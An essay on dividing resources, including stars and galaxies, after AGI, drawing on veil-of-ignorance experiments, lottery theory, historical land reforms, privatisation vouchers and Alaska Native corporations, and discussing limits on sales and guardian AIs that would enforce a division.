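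Michelbach and colleagues asked people to rate nine income distributions for a society they didn't belong to. Most weighed several principles, but a considerable minority gave priority to the poorest, as Rawls would. *Decisions behind the veil* reports wide support for maximising the total and for fair equality of opportunity, with maximising the total ranked first. The options and how experimenters present them evidently affect what people choose.

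It is also unclear whether choices behind a veil of ignorance show a sense of fairness or just a dislike of risk. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) compares people's choices about a whole group's wealth with their choices between gambles that carry the same personal risk. People fell into distinct types, some favouring equality and others a larger total, and their type didn't depend on how they felt about risk.

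In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a game about harvesting trees. Some players had much better positions than others, and participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible. In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high among participants who didn't know their position as among those who did.

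Participants then moved to new positions and chose again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil did so again, even though it was now against their interests. Among those who had known their position from the start, only 30 percent did so. But in the fifth study, which labelled the principles only A and B, the veil had no significant effect. None of the studies offered a floor as an option, so they don't contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer's result.

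Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. In the main version, 29 of 33 groups chose the highest average with a floor, compared with 23 of 34 groups in the human baseline. When the agents ran on Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the floor, compared with 4 of 33 on American models. When the agents' descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. A founding body that asked AI systems to choose a rule could therefore get a different answer by changing the model or the language.

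### What need means when there is plenty

If the founders guaranteed everyone on Earth $11,000 a year, the annual cost would be $88 trillion, or 73 percent of the world's present output. If output grew a thousandfold, the same guarantee would cost less than 0.1 percent of it.

A fixed floor would then be easy to provide and hard to oppose, but the founders would still need another rule for dividing the other 99.9 percent. The principle that Moehler defends would meet basic needs first and leave the rest to bargaining power. The principle that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students preferred would send the rest wherever it raised the average most.

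An income floor that rises in proportion to the average takes up the same share of total income however rich society becomes. If the floor is half the average, that share is half. Even if one person received all the rest, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.5, far below the 0.95 that Trammell and Patel think possible for incomes if all income came from capital.

One objection to dividing according to need is that it is only a partial form of equality, since a person with a comfortable home doesn't need a bigger one just because a stranger bought a galaxy. But some needs do depend on what other people have. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* therefore proposes two thresholds, one that is fixed and objective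 and another that changes with what counts as fair relative to other people.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggested a more specific standard, that people should have whatever they need to escape oppression and take part in society as equal citizens. How much they need depends on how powerful others are. If the richest person spends 10,000 units on persuading voters, and an ordinary citizen needs a hundredth of that to get a hearing, the floor has to include 100 units for politics. If that spending grows a thousandfold, this part of the floor has to grow in proportion.

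The founders could reduce that cost by capping what anyone may spend on politics. Under Anderson's standard, limiting the people at the top can therefore help meet everyone else's needs. The floor might also have to include some control over productive assets, so that a few owners couldn't cut off everyone else's income.

### Whether anyone could have enough years

Life extension is the hardest case for a fixed floor, because a person who has lived for a thousand years may want another year as much as anyone does now, and will die without the resources to get it.

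Suppose each unit in the three-person example sustains a century of life, and the third person's body takes two and a half times as much to maintain. Equal shares then give the three people 4,000, 4,000 and 1,600 years. Crisp suggested that about 80 years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. Guaranteeing that would take only 3.6 of the 120 units, and the third person would have no further claim based on need, despite dying 2,400 years before the others. If that seems unfair, it must be because the others get more, or because extra years still matter morally above any threshold, since 1,600 years is not short by present standards.

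Counting whatever keeps someone alive as a need goes too far in the other direction. No division of 120 units could then meet everyone's needs, because each person dies when their share runs out. The founders could at most make the shares last equally long. Each share would then last about 2,670 years, and the third person would get more than half of the resources. If the third person's body took a hundred times as many resources to maintain as each of the others', that person would get 98 percent, and all three would live for less than 120 years.

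Priority weighting doesn't require an upper limit on need. If the founders maximised the sum of the square roots of people's years of life, ten more years would count about nine times as much for someone who would otherwise die at 30 as for someone who would otherwise die at 3,000. The older person would still have some claim, but the younger person would usually take priority unless treating them cost much more. The founders could also guarantee everyone an ordinary lifespan, cover unchosen differences in the cost of living up to a fixed limit, and divide the rest equally. The limit would keep one person's very high costs from using up the resources needed to extend everyone else's lives.

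The founders would also have to decide what counts as a year for a digital mind. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human could experience 4,000 years in four calendar years. If the founders counted calendar years, the mind would seem to have died in infancy and would have a very strong claim to more. If they counted experienced years, it would have lived as long as the first two people in the example.

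## Using lotteries for what cannot be split

Equal shares, floors and priority weighting all work best when founders can divide things as finely as they like, but some things lose most of their value when divided. A few ridges near the Moon's south pole get sunlight for most of the year but have room for only a few bases. A governing council may have a single chair. Someone has to get the first dose of a treatment that reverses ageing, and the first ship to another star will have a limited number of berths.

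Whole star systems are a less clear case, because the income from a system can be divided but control of it is hard to divide. Billions of people could share a star's energy, but they might not be able to live in the same system under incompatible laws, especially if one group could build weapons that threatened the rest.

### What founders could do instead

The founders could let one person buy out the other. Suppose a lunar ridge is worth 100 to Mei and 60 to Omar, and they have equal claims to it. A coin toss is worth 50 to Mei and 30 to Omar on average. If Mei instead takes the ridge and pays Omar 40, she gains 60 and he gains 40, so both do better than with the coin toss.

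This works if Mei has 40 to spare, as she probably would after an equal division of everything else. If wealth is very unequal, a sale favours the rich, whether or not they want the ridge more. Money also can't make up for some losses. A payment is of little use to someone who will die without the treatment. And few people would want judges to buy their seats.

Rotation suits offices and some sites. Ancient Athens chose most of its officials by lot for one-year terms, though it elected its generals. But rotation can't help when two people need the same dose this month, and even where rotation works, someone has to go first.

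Shared ownership avoids choosing a winner, but it requires the owners to agree on everything. Six Christian denominations share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem. A wooden ladder has stood on a ledge above its entrance almost continuously since the eighteenth century because no denomination may move it without the others' consent.

The remaining option is to let whoever arrives first keep what they reach. In space, this could be very wasteful. Forethought warns that people might burn up resources to send more probes at speeds closer to that of light, although it is unsure how much they would waste. If the founders held a lottery before any probe left, and could enforce the result, arriving early would not give anyone ownership, so there would be much less reason to race.

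### Why a draw can be fair

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes claims, which are reasons to give someone a thing because it is owed to them, from other reasons, such as the good it would do. In his view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

If two people have equal claims to one dose, giving it to either satisfies one claim completely and the other not at all. Destroying the dose would treat them equally but help nobody. Broome thinks a lottery is the best compromise, because an equal chance partly satisfies each claim. The result is still somewhat unfair, since only one of them gets the dose, but less unfair than simply choosing one.

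One could object that a chance is worth nothing to the patient who loses, since they are no healthier than if an official had picked the other patient.

The political theorist Peter Stone gives a different defence in *Why Lotteries Are Just* (2007), which doesn't assume that a chance has value in itself. An official might choose a cousin, someone who paid a bribe, or a member of the official's own ethnic group. A draw prevents this by excluding all reasons for choosing one person over another. It excludes good reasons too, so the founders should first use whatever good reasons they have to narrow the field, and hold a draw only among those who remain.

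Stone's argument depends on nobody being able to predict or control the result. This is easy to get wrong even when nobody cheats. In the 1969 US draft lottery, officials mixed the capsules containing birthdays so badly that men born late in the year were more likely to get low numbers, which meant an earlier call-up.

Rival powers could run a draw without trusting one another. To choose among ten claimants, each power would write down a number from 0 to 9 and seal it. They would then open all the numbers, add them up and use the last digit of the total to pick the winner. If even one power chose its number at random, and nobody could see or change a sealed number, every claimant would have one chance in ten. But the seals would probably be cryptographic, so a power whose AI could secretly break them could choose the winner.

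### When one claim is stronger

Broome's theory extends to unequal claims. In a weighted lottery, each person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total. With claims of strength 3 and 2, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. Hospitals in Pittsburgh used a weighted lottery in 2020 when they didn't have enough remdesivir for their COVID-19 patients. They gave better odds to essential workers and to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

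Critics ask why the person with the weaker claim should ever win. Suppose the strength of each patient's claim reflects how long they would live with the treatment, and one would live 30 years and the other 20. Giving it to the first patient saves 30 years. The weighted lottery saves 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 years on average, and a fair coin saves 25. If the second patient wins, the first can complain that everyone agreed theirs was the stronger claim.

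Broome can reply that always favouring the stronger claim would treat the second patient, whose claim has strength 2, the same as someone with no claim. He also accepts that fairness is only one consideration, so the founders could skip the draw when it would sacrifice too much. With claims of strength 30 and 1, they might reasonably decide that a 3 percent chance for the weaker claimant isn't worth the risk to the stronger one.

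Stone's argument gives weighted lotteries less support. If a reason is good enough to improve someone's odds, it is unclear why it shouldn't settle the matter. Being unsure which claim is stronger isn't enough to justify a draw either. If the founders are 70 percent confident that one claim is stronger, they are more likely to be right if they choose it than if they draw lots.

A weighted lottery rewards exaggeration less than a rule that the stronger claim always wins. Under that rule, someone who inflates a claim from 2 to 3.1 against a rival's 3 goes from certain defeat to certain victory. In a weighted lottery, their chance rises only from 40 to about 51 percent. This matters most for claims based on need or past contributions, which people can easily overstate.

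Some claims shouldn't go into a draw. If settlers stole a sacred mountain and the founders decide to return it, the owners' descendants shouldn't have to win it in a lottery against people who want to ski there, even with odds of 100 to 1 in their favour.

### An equal chance at every star

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* deals with space in an epilogue and a supplement. One commenter on the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* describes people as holding tickets that are each worth, in expectation, a ten-billionth of what humanity can reach. Astral Codex Ten refers to a discussion of what type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. Lotteries and auctions could work together, since people could use equal claims to bid for particular places or trade whatever they had drawn.

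In the simplest lottery, the founders would hold a separate draw for every parcel of space and give each person an equal chance in each one. Suppose there are 10 billion people and 100 billion stars, roughly the number in the Milky Way. Each person would get ten stars on average. The chance of getting none is the chance of losing every draw:

(1 − 1/10,000,000,000)^100,000,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.0045%

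That is a small chance, but it would leave about 450,000 people with nothing. About one person in 15 would get five stars or fewer, and the luckiest person on Earth would probably get around 36.

For comparison, *If stars were given out today* calculates how many stars people would get if they received them in proportion to their present wealth. A star in the Milky Way would cost about $4,500, and Elon Musk's fortune at the end of 2024 would have bought him about 100 million of them. The 39.5 percent of people with less than $10,000 hold 0.5 percent of the world's wealth, so they would average about a sixth of a star each.

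The lottery becomes much riskier if the parcels are galaxies. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that humanity could still reach about 20 billion of them.

| What people draw for | Average per person | Chance of getting none | People who get none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion stars | 10 | 0.0045% | 450,000 |
| 20 billion galaxies | 2 | 13.5% | 1.35 billion |

Nobody needs to end up with nothing in either case. The founders could deal out the parcels at random so that everyone got exactly ten stars or two galaxies, with chance deciding only which ones. Separate draws make sense only when there are fewer parcels than people, as with the lunar ridges.

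Dealing out galaxies by lottery doesn't make the shares equal in value, because a large galaxy can have thousands of times as many stars as a small one. The founders could first group galaxies into bundles of similar size, or they could hold a separate draw for each star in the reachable universe. The figures in *If stars were given out today* imply about 2 × 10^21 reachable stars, or 200 billion per person. Over that many draws, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out, and most people would end up within about 450,000 stars, or 0.0002 percent, of the average.

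But each person's stars would then be scattered across 20 billion galaxies, about ten in each, among other people's stars. Someone who wanted to found a society under its own laws would first have to trade for neighbouring stars. Smaller parcels therefore reduce the risk of an unlucky draw but make the winnings harder to use.

### Pooling tickets

People could also reduce the risk themselves by agreeing before the draw to share whatever they win. If each person would get *m* parcels on average and *n* people form a pool, then:

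Chance that the pool wins nothing ≈ e^(−*mn*)

Typical deviation from the average, per member ≈ √(*m*/*n*)

The table applies this to separate draws for galaxies, where *m* is 2.

| People in the pool | Chance of winning nothing | Typical deviation per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 1.4 galaxies |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1 galaxy |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | 0.45 galaxies |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.14 galaxies |

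If everyone on Earth joined a pool of ten, there would be a billion pools and only about two of them would win nothing. The number of people without a galaxy would fall from 1.35 billion to around 20. If everyone joined a single pool, no risk would remain and each person would have an equal share in a common fund. The draw would then decide only who looked after which galaxy.

Pooling can't change anyone's chance of controlling a single prize, but it can spread the income from it. A thousand people who want the same lunar ridge could agree that the lottery winner will run a base there and pay the others most of the rent.

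People who want to pool their winnings have to agree before the draw, because afterwards the winners have nothing to gain from sharing. The agreement also has to hold across enormous distances. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to use some resources for the other's purposes. Andy cheats, but the news takes two million years to reach Earl, who keeps the deal until then. Forethought suggests that people could ask the guardian AI that travels with every probe to enforce such contracts on the spot. Without that kind of enforcement, people would be safer pooling with others whose winnings were nearby, but they can't know before the draw who those people will be.

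### Georgia's land lotteries

The American state of Georgia gave away most of its land by lottery in the early nineteenth century. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie have studied the results, focusing on the 1832 lottery. Nearly every eligible white man took part, and roughly one in five won a parcel, typically of 160 acres. Winners didn't have to live on the land or farm it, and they could sell it immediately.

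The land belonged to the Cherokee, and many of them were still living on it when Georgia held the lottery. The US Army forced most of those who remained to leave in 1838, and thousands died during the removal. Enslaved people couldn't enter the lottery. The draw was fair to the entrants in Stone's sense, but that had no bearing on whether Georgia had any right to the land.

Because chance decided who won, Bleakley and Ferrie could compare winners with similar men who lost. They used the 1850 census to find men who had probably been eligible, and looked for their names in the list of winners. *Up from Poverty?* (2013) reports that after 18 years the winners were richer on average, by about the median wealth of the time. But most of the difference came from men who moved from the middle of the distribution to the top. Winners were about as likely as losers to still be poor.

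The advantage hardly reached the next generation. *Shocking Behavior* (2016) finds that winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons grew up no richer or more literate than the sons of losers, and their grandchildren did no better at school.

This suggests that a lucky draw doesn't have to create a lasting aristocracy. However, the losers' sons could catch up by working, which wouldn't be possible without wages. The result is also discouraging for founders who hope a single grant will lift people out of poverty.

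The lot sizes Georgia chose had a longer-lasting effect than the luck of the draw. Sizes varied by district, and some lots were much too large or too small for an efficient farm. Owners were free to split or combine them. But Bleakley and Ferrie estimate in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier* (2014) that farms kept roughly the size of the original lots for 50 to 80 years, and that the effect took about 150 years to disappear. They calculate that the badly sized lots reduced land values by around 20 percent in the late nineteenth century.

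Farmers probably found it hard to merge lots because they had to bargain with several neighbours, any of whom could hold out for more. AI negotiators might make this much easier, but someone with ten stars in each of 20 billion galaxies would have far more neighbours to bargain with. Founders who plan to rely on trade after a lottery should therefore choose the size of the parcels carefully.

### Why the United States stopped raffling the airwaves

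In the early 1980s, the US Federal Communications Commission had to decide which companies could use radio frequencies for mobile phones. It first held hearings to compare the applicants, but these were slow and expensive. Congress allowed the commission to use lotteries instead, and from 1984 the commission awarded most of its cellular licences that way.

Almost anyone could apply, and the commission received nearly 400,000 applications. Firms sprang up to fill in the forms for people who had no intention of running a phone company. The economist John McMillan reports in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994) that the winner of the Cape Cod licence sold it to the phone company Southwestern Bell for $41 million.

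The applications also wasted money. If a licence is worth $41 million and an application costs $1,000, applying is worthwhile on average until there are 41,000 applications, when the applicants have together spent as much as the licence is worth. Phone companies then had to spend years buying licences from scattered winners before they could build large networks. The public got nothing for the frequencies. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, the commission held the first one in 1994, and Congress ended most of the remaining lotteries in 1997.

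A founding body could avoid a flood of applications by automatically giving everyone one ticket, although it would need a rule for digital minds that copy themselves to get more tickets. The lost revenue is a stronger reason to prefer an auction if the winner would probably sell anyway. If a site is worth $10 billion, auctioning it and sharing the proceeds among 10 billion people gives each of them a certain $1. A lottery gives each of them one chance in 10 billion of winning the site, which the winner would probably sell to the same buyer.

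## Setting the terms of sale and release

If the winner of a lottery can sell the prize the next day, the draw mostly determines who gets some money. Equal shares can also end up with a few buyers if people are free to sell them. Suppose 100 people receive 100 units of space each, and five of them have enough wealth on Earth to buy whatever the others offer. If 60 of the others sell everything, the five end up with 6,500 of the 10,000 units. If nobody may sell, they keep 500. If the founders hand out only a tenth of the units at first, the same sales leave the five with 650, and the other 9,000 can still be allocated later. These rules may not last if the five run the office that records who owns what.

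Governments have faced the same choices when they divided up farmland, factories and company shares.

### Land reform in East Asia

Japan's reform took place under the American-led occupation after the Second World War. According to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, by Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, the government bought all the farmland that absentee landlords rented out. It also bought whatever resident landlords rented out beyond about one hectare, and any land of their own beyond about three hectares. It sold 1.74 million hectares to 4.75 million tenants. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, puts the area at 2 million hectares and calculates that the average share of farmland worked by its owners rose from 57 to 89 percent between 1947 and 1950.

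The government paid landlords less than 30,000 yen for three hectares of dry fields, under a third of an industrial worker's annual pay in 1950. The price stayed fixed while consumer prices rose 73 percent in 1948 and another 25 percent in 1949. Tenants could spread their payments over 30 years, but inflation shrank the debt so fast that most paid it off within a year or two.

Farmers did much of the enforcement. *Land Reform in Japan* (1951) describes 11,392 local commissions, which farmers elected from among themselves. In 1952, the year the occupation ended, Japan passed a law that strictly regulated further transfers of farmland. The landlords didn't return, though many Western observers had expected them to as soon as the troops left.

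South Korea's land reform began in 1948, when the American military government sold tenants about 200,000 hectares that had belonged to Japanese owners. From 1950 the South Korean government bought farmland that owners didn't work themselves, along with any holdings above three hectares. It sold around 330,000 hectares to tenants for one and a half times a year's harvest, payable over five years. Landlords who expected the law had already sold even more land privately. Those who waited were paid in bonds, which lost most of their value to wartime inflation.

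Tenants farmed about two thirds of South Korea's farmland in 1945 but less than a tenth by 1951. Recipients couldn't sell their land until they had paid for it, and the three-hectare ceiling lasted for decades. Renting came back anyway as owners and their heirs moved to the cities. By the mid-1980s, farmers rented about 30 percent of the land.

*Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) describes three steps. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the harvest. From 1951 it sold public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese owners, to about 140,000 households for 2.5 times the annual yield. From 1953 it broke up larger private holdings and transferred about 139,000 hectares to 195,000 households. These recipients couldn't sell for ten years unless they paid early, and officials checked regularly that nobody was reversing the reform. Tenants made up 36 percent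 of farm households in 1950 and 21.5 percent in 1961.

Taiwan's landlords received undervalued bonds and shares in state companies, and local elites soon acquired the shares. Ownership of the land, which had limits on resale, stayed dispersed in the same reform. The resale limits may explain the difference, but the tenants also knew what their fields were worth, while many landlords had probably never owned a share before.

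### What the reforms caused

These figures show that ownership spread, but not how much the limits on resale helped to keep it widespread, because none of the three countries had a comparable region without those limits. The causal studies mostly test whether redistribution made farms more productive.

In *Do partial land rights increase productivity and investment?*, Takayama, Matsuda and colleagues (2022) found that Japan's land reform had almost no effect on rice farms' productivity or investment in the following season. They used farm records from 1947 and 1948 to compare tenants whom the reform had affected to different degrees. Because the new owners could hardly sell their land, the result suggests that secure ownership alone doesn't raise output quickly.

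Kitamura finds larger effects later. When cheap farm machines became available in the late 1950s, places where more farmers owned their land bought many more of them, and more young people left for the cities. Farm incomes also rose. The effects were larger where more people belonged to the cooperatives that lent money to farmers, so credit may have been part of the reason. *The Fable of Land Reform*, by contrast, argues that farmers became richer but lost access to the capital they needed, and that the reform therefore slowed productivity growth.

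Kim and Wang find that selling public land in Taiwan raised rice yields, but explains at most a sixth of their growth in the 1950s. Breaking up private estates didn't raise yields, perhaps because the new farms were too small, and it pushed women into factory work. People who credit land reform with East Asia's economic miracle have probably overstated its effect.

The political effects may matter more to a founding body. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025) estimate in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* that the land reforms increased support for conservative parties in Japan and for the ruling Nationalists in Taiwan, and that in Japan the effect passed to the next generation. Their survey evidence suggests that people who had received land wanted political stability, so dividing resources widely can create millions of people who will defend the division.

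### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

In October 1992 Russia began giving each of its 148 million citizens a voucher that they could exchange for shares in state companies. By the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994, the government had privatised some 15,000 companies. People could sell their vouchers immediately, and the price never rose much above $20, at which all the vouchers together were worth about $3 billion.

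Forethought uses Russia as a warning. Most Russians were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. But resale was only part of the cause. Managers and workers could buy much of their own companies on favourable terms, and initially ended up with about two thirds of the shares. In 1995 and 1996 the government also handed stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metals companies to a few bankers in rigged auctions that did not involve vouchers. By 2003, according to the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 business groups accounted for about 39 percent of sales in the industries they surveyed. It is unclear how much lower that figure would have been if Russia had banned the sale of vouchers.

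Czechoslovakia banned the sale of its privatization vouchers, but ownership became concentrated anyway. In 1992 about 8.5 million people each paid around 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, for a book of vouchers, which they could use to bid for shares or hand to an investment fund. One fund company promised to pay people ten times what their vouchers had cost. Funds collected about 72 percent of the vouchers in the first round, and the dozen or so largest received more than 40 percent.

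A fund could hold no more than 20 percent of any one company, but several funds under the same management could act together. Some managers sold company assets cheaply to firms they owned, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Small shareholders still had their shares, but these were often worth much less. A founding body that bans the sale of shares would also have to regulate whoever manages them.

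### Alaska's unsaleable shares

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 is the closest precedent for shares that people can't sell. *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how Alaska Natives gave up their land claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. The act put most of this into twelve regional corporations and some 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for people who lived outside Alaska, got money but no land. Eligible people alive on the day the act became law could receive up to 100 shares in a regional corporation.

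The act originally banned the sale of shares for 20 years. In 1988 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. A Senate committee feared that many shareholders still lacked the experience to sell without losing Native control. Opponents objected that the original act had promised people a chance to sell at fair value in 1991, and that the voting procedure was very burdensome.

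Shareholders also can't pledge their shares, and creditors can't seize them, even in bankruptcy, as *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations* explains. None of the twelve regional corporations in Alaska appears to have lifted the ban. In 2010 they had combined revenues of almost $8.2 billion.

A ban on sales doesn't stop managers from losing money, however. At least two regional corporations went bankrupt in their early decades, and the thirteenth, for people outside Alaska, has been largely insolvent since 2007. Only the other twelve share 70 percent of their income from timber and minerals according to how many people enrolled in each region, which protects regions with few resources.

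A ban also fails to provide for people born later. They can inherit shares, but they get new ones only if existing shareholders vote to issue them, and by 2012 shareholders at only five of the thirteen regional corporations had done so. The total number of shareholders had still grown from about 79,000 to more than 111,000. Existing shareholders have a reason to refuse, because if 10,000 of them admit 5,000 more on equal terms, each existing shareholder's dividend falls by a third.

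### How far these cases carry over

Ownership stayed dispersed longest where the law limited transfers, recipients already used what they received, and someone stronger than the old owners enforced the division. These conditions mostly occurred together, so the six cases can't show which one mattered most. Alaska suggests that a ban on transfers can last without an army to enforce it, but the ban there protected assets that Congress had already agreed to give up.

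Dispersed land ownership also didn't keep wealth dispersed. In South Korea, family-owned conglomerates came to dominate the economy while farmers still held their small plots. A founding body could similarly ban the sale of stars and still see control pass to the people who own the spacecraft.

All three East Asian reforms depended on unusual outside pressure. Kitamura says Japan's would have been impossible without the Allies. In Taiwan, the Nationalists had just lost mainland China to Communists who promised peasants land, and American aid paid for much of the reform. The Nationalists also needed local support and owned little of the private land they broke up. South Korea's Communist rival in the North had already redistributed land in 1946.

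After AGI, the strongest party might own most of what the founders want to divide, and it might not need anyone's support. Rival superpowers could still compete for people's loyalty, but only while it was useful to them. This is a reason to agree on a division before governments stop depending on workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Japan is a somewhat more encouraging example of whether a division can last, because the one made there outlasted the occupation. But the new owners were a large part of the electorate, and the government had to care about their votes.

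### The dispute over selling galaxies

A critic of *AI 2040* argued in 2026 that making claims to space sellable would let people turn whatever wealth they had when AGI arrived into permanent control of space. The critic would make the claims inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. American law already stops people from selling their organs or assigning their Social Security benefits to someone else.

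One commenter doubts that many people would sell. The commenter argues that if everyone received a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims.

Whether buyers have enough money depends on the price. Suppose the world's assets are worth $500 trillion, and 20 billion reachable galaxies are together worth the same. Each galaxy would then cost $25,000, and buyers with $100 trillion could afford a fifth of them. At $2,500 each, the same buyers could afford all of them twice over. Russians accepted very low prices because they were poor and didn't know what their vouchers were worth.

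Astral Codex Ten reports that the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040* rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so hardly anyone would need to sell a galaxy for $2,500. People might still misjudge a galaxy's value, especially if they couldn't imagine what to do with it. Another commenter expects that if galaxies sold too cheaply, a later government would cancel the sales or shoot down the new owners' probes, which would give buyers some reason not to exploit such mistakes.

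More seriously, a ban prevents useful trades. In the earlier example, Ana preferred land and Ben preferred space, and trading raised the value of each person's share from 20 to 30. Under a complete ban, both shares would stay at 20. The critic replies that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home.

But selling the output can amount to selling the share. If people discount future income by 5 percent a year, a 20-year lease transfers 62 percent of a share's value and a 50-year lease transfers 91 percent. An effective ban would have to limit leases to perhaps five years, so that each lease transfers only 22 percent. It would also have to limit how fast people could use up a star, since someone who sold all its energy within a century would have nothing left.

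The AI Futures Project considered making people wait before they could sell, but described even that as somewhat paternalistic. The critic points out that people can't sell themselves into slavery, even willingly. This comparison is persuasive for the resources someone needs to stay alive, but less persuasive for resources far beyond that, such as a second galaxy. The founders could make a basic share inalienable and let people trade the rest.

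*Liberalism Forever* defends ordinary liberal institutions, and its defence suggests a broader case against permanent bans on sales. If market democracies can usually avoid predicted crises, the founders could allow sales and let later voters correct the results. This would work only if voters could still overrule the largest owners.

### Waiting periods, caps, taxes and staged release

Several compromises are possible between free sale and a complete ban. The table uses the earlier example of the 100 people with 100 units each, and we assume that 60 of them want to sell everything to the five rich buyers. For the waiting period, we assume that half of the 60 change their minds before it ends.

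| Rule | What the five buyers hold |
|---|---|
| Free sale | 65% |
| Sale after 20 years | 35% |
| A quarter of everything sold goes to a common fund | 50%, with 15% in the fund |
| Nobody may hold more than three original shares | 15% |
| Nobody may sell more than a tenth of their share | 11% |
| The founders release a tenth, which people can sell | 6.5%, with 90% still undivided |
| No sale | 5% |

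A waiting period helps only if people learn something or become less desperate in the meantime. The United States tried one starting in 1887, when it divided many Native American reservations into individual plots that the government was supposed to hold in trust for 25 years. Congress later let officials end the trust early, and by 1934 Native owners had lost roughly 27 million acres of these plots through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud. Founders who choose a waiting period should also refuse to enforce any contract signed during it that commits someone to sell afterwards. Otherwise, buyers will get people to sign such contracts on the first day.

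A cap on how much each person can sell limits the damage from a bad decision, as long as the cap is calculated from the original share. If people could sell a tenth of whatever they had left each time, someone who did so 20 times would keep only 12 percent of the original. A cap on how much anyone can own requires the authorities to know who really controls each share, since a rich buyer could buy through relatives or shell companies. Legally separate owners can also have the same manager, as the Czech funds showed.

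A tax on transfers raises revenue for everyone else and may discourage people from selling. But a buyer who never sells again pays it only once. A yearly tax on large holdings would keep raising revenue, but a powerful owner could resist it more easily because the government would have to collect it every year.

Staged release gives the founders a chance to correct their mistakes. The AI Futures Project has suggested distributing 10 percent of space resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. But if the rules and people's behaviour stayed the same, the five buyers would own 65 percent of everything by the end. Early winners might use their gains to influence later rounds, and people could create copies of themselves to claim more.

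The founders would lose little by waiting at first. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of it out of reach each year, so a thousand-year delay would forfeit about 0.00002 percent. But if each interval in the schedule kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would be due in ten billion years, when much of it would be out of reach. The founders would need a shorter schedule, or they could send probes to secure everything early and decide later who owns it.

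### Limits on deals before the division

People might also sign away their shares before they receive them. Forethought favours allowing some of these deals but suggests several safeguards:

- People would have to pass a rigorous test to show that they understood what they were giving up.
- Courts could cancel a deal if someone had seriously misjudged it, given what they could have known at the time.
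- Nobody could stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim.
- The law could forbid harmful uses of the resources, such as building weapons.

A strict test might exclude people who would have benefited from a deal, and somebody would have to decide what counts as good judgement. Courts would also have to distinguish a mistake from ordinary regret. If Bob insures Annie against a loss that never happens, he hasn't cheated her just because she would now like her payment back. Forethought suggests the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model cancel a badly conceived deal. But the people most likely to sign a terrible contract might leave that clause out, so the law might have to require it.

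The cap seems the most reliable of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular deal. It would also limit useful insurance, since someone who could pledge only a tenth of a future windfall couldn't protect themselves against losing most of it.

### Enforcing the terms across space

Distant settlers could ignore the division unless something enforced it. The guardian AI that Forethought proposes for every probe could stop settlers from launching more probes without a copy of it on board, and could perhaps collect taxes. Founders could delay the first launches until they had carefully chosen the AI's rules.

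Such guardians could enforce a ban on sales more easily than a free market. Each guardian could carry the original list of owners and reject any other claim. If people could sell, someone might sell the same star to a buyer on Earth and another in the Andromeda galaxy, and the record of one sale would take about 2.5 million years to reach the other buyer. The founders could require every sale to go through a registry near the star, but then a distant buyer might wait millions of years for confirmation.

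Forethought admits that launching the guardians would be a form of lock-in. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could permanently prevent moral progress, and someone could evade or rewrite rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, for example after a universal vote. But a guardian a million light-years away would keep enforcing the old rules for at least a million years after the vote, and it would need some way to tell a real update from a forged one.

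Using several designs would reduce the risk that one bug affects every settlement. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If all the guardians share one design, they have a 1 percent chance of all failing. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one fails rises to 63 percent, but each failure affects only a hundredth of the settlements. Many designs are therefore safer if a failure only lets someone steal a neighbour's star, but a single design is safer if one rogue settlement could destroy everyone.

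Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. This would end the surveillance, but also any protection against cruelty within a galaxy. If the guardians had enforced a ban on sales until then, local rulers could take over other people's shares as soon as the guardians were gone.

### Noticing failure in time

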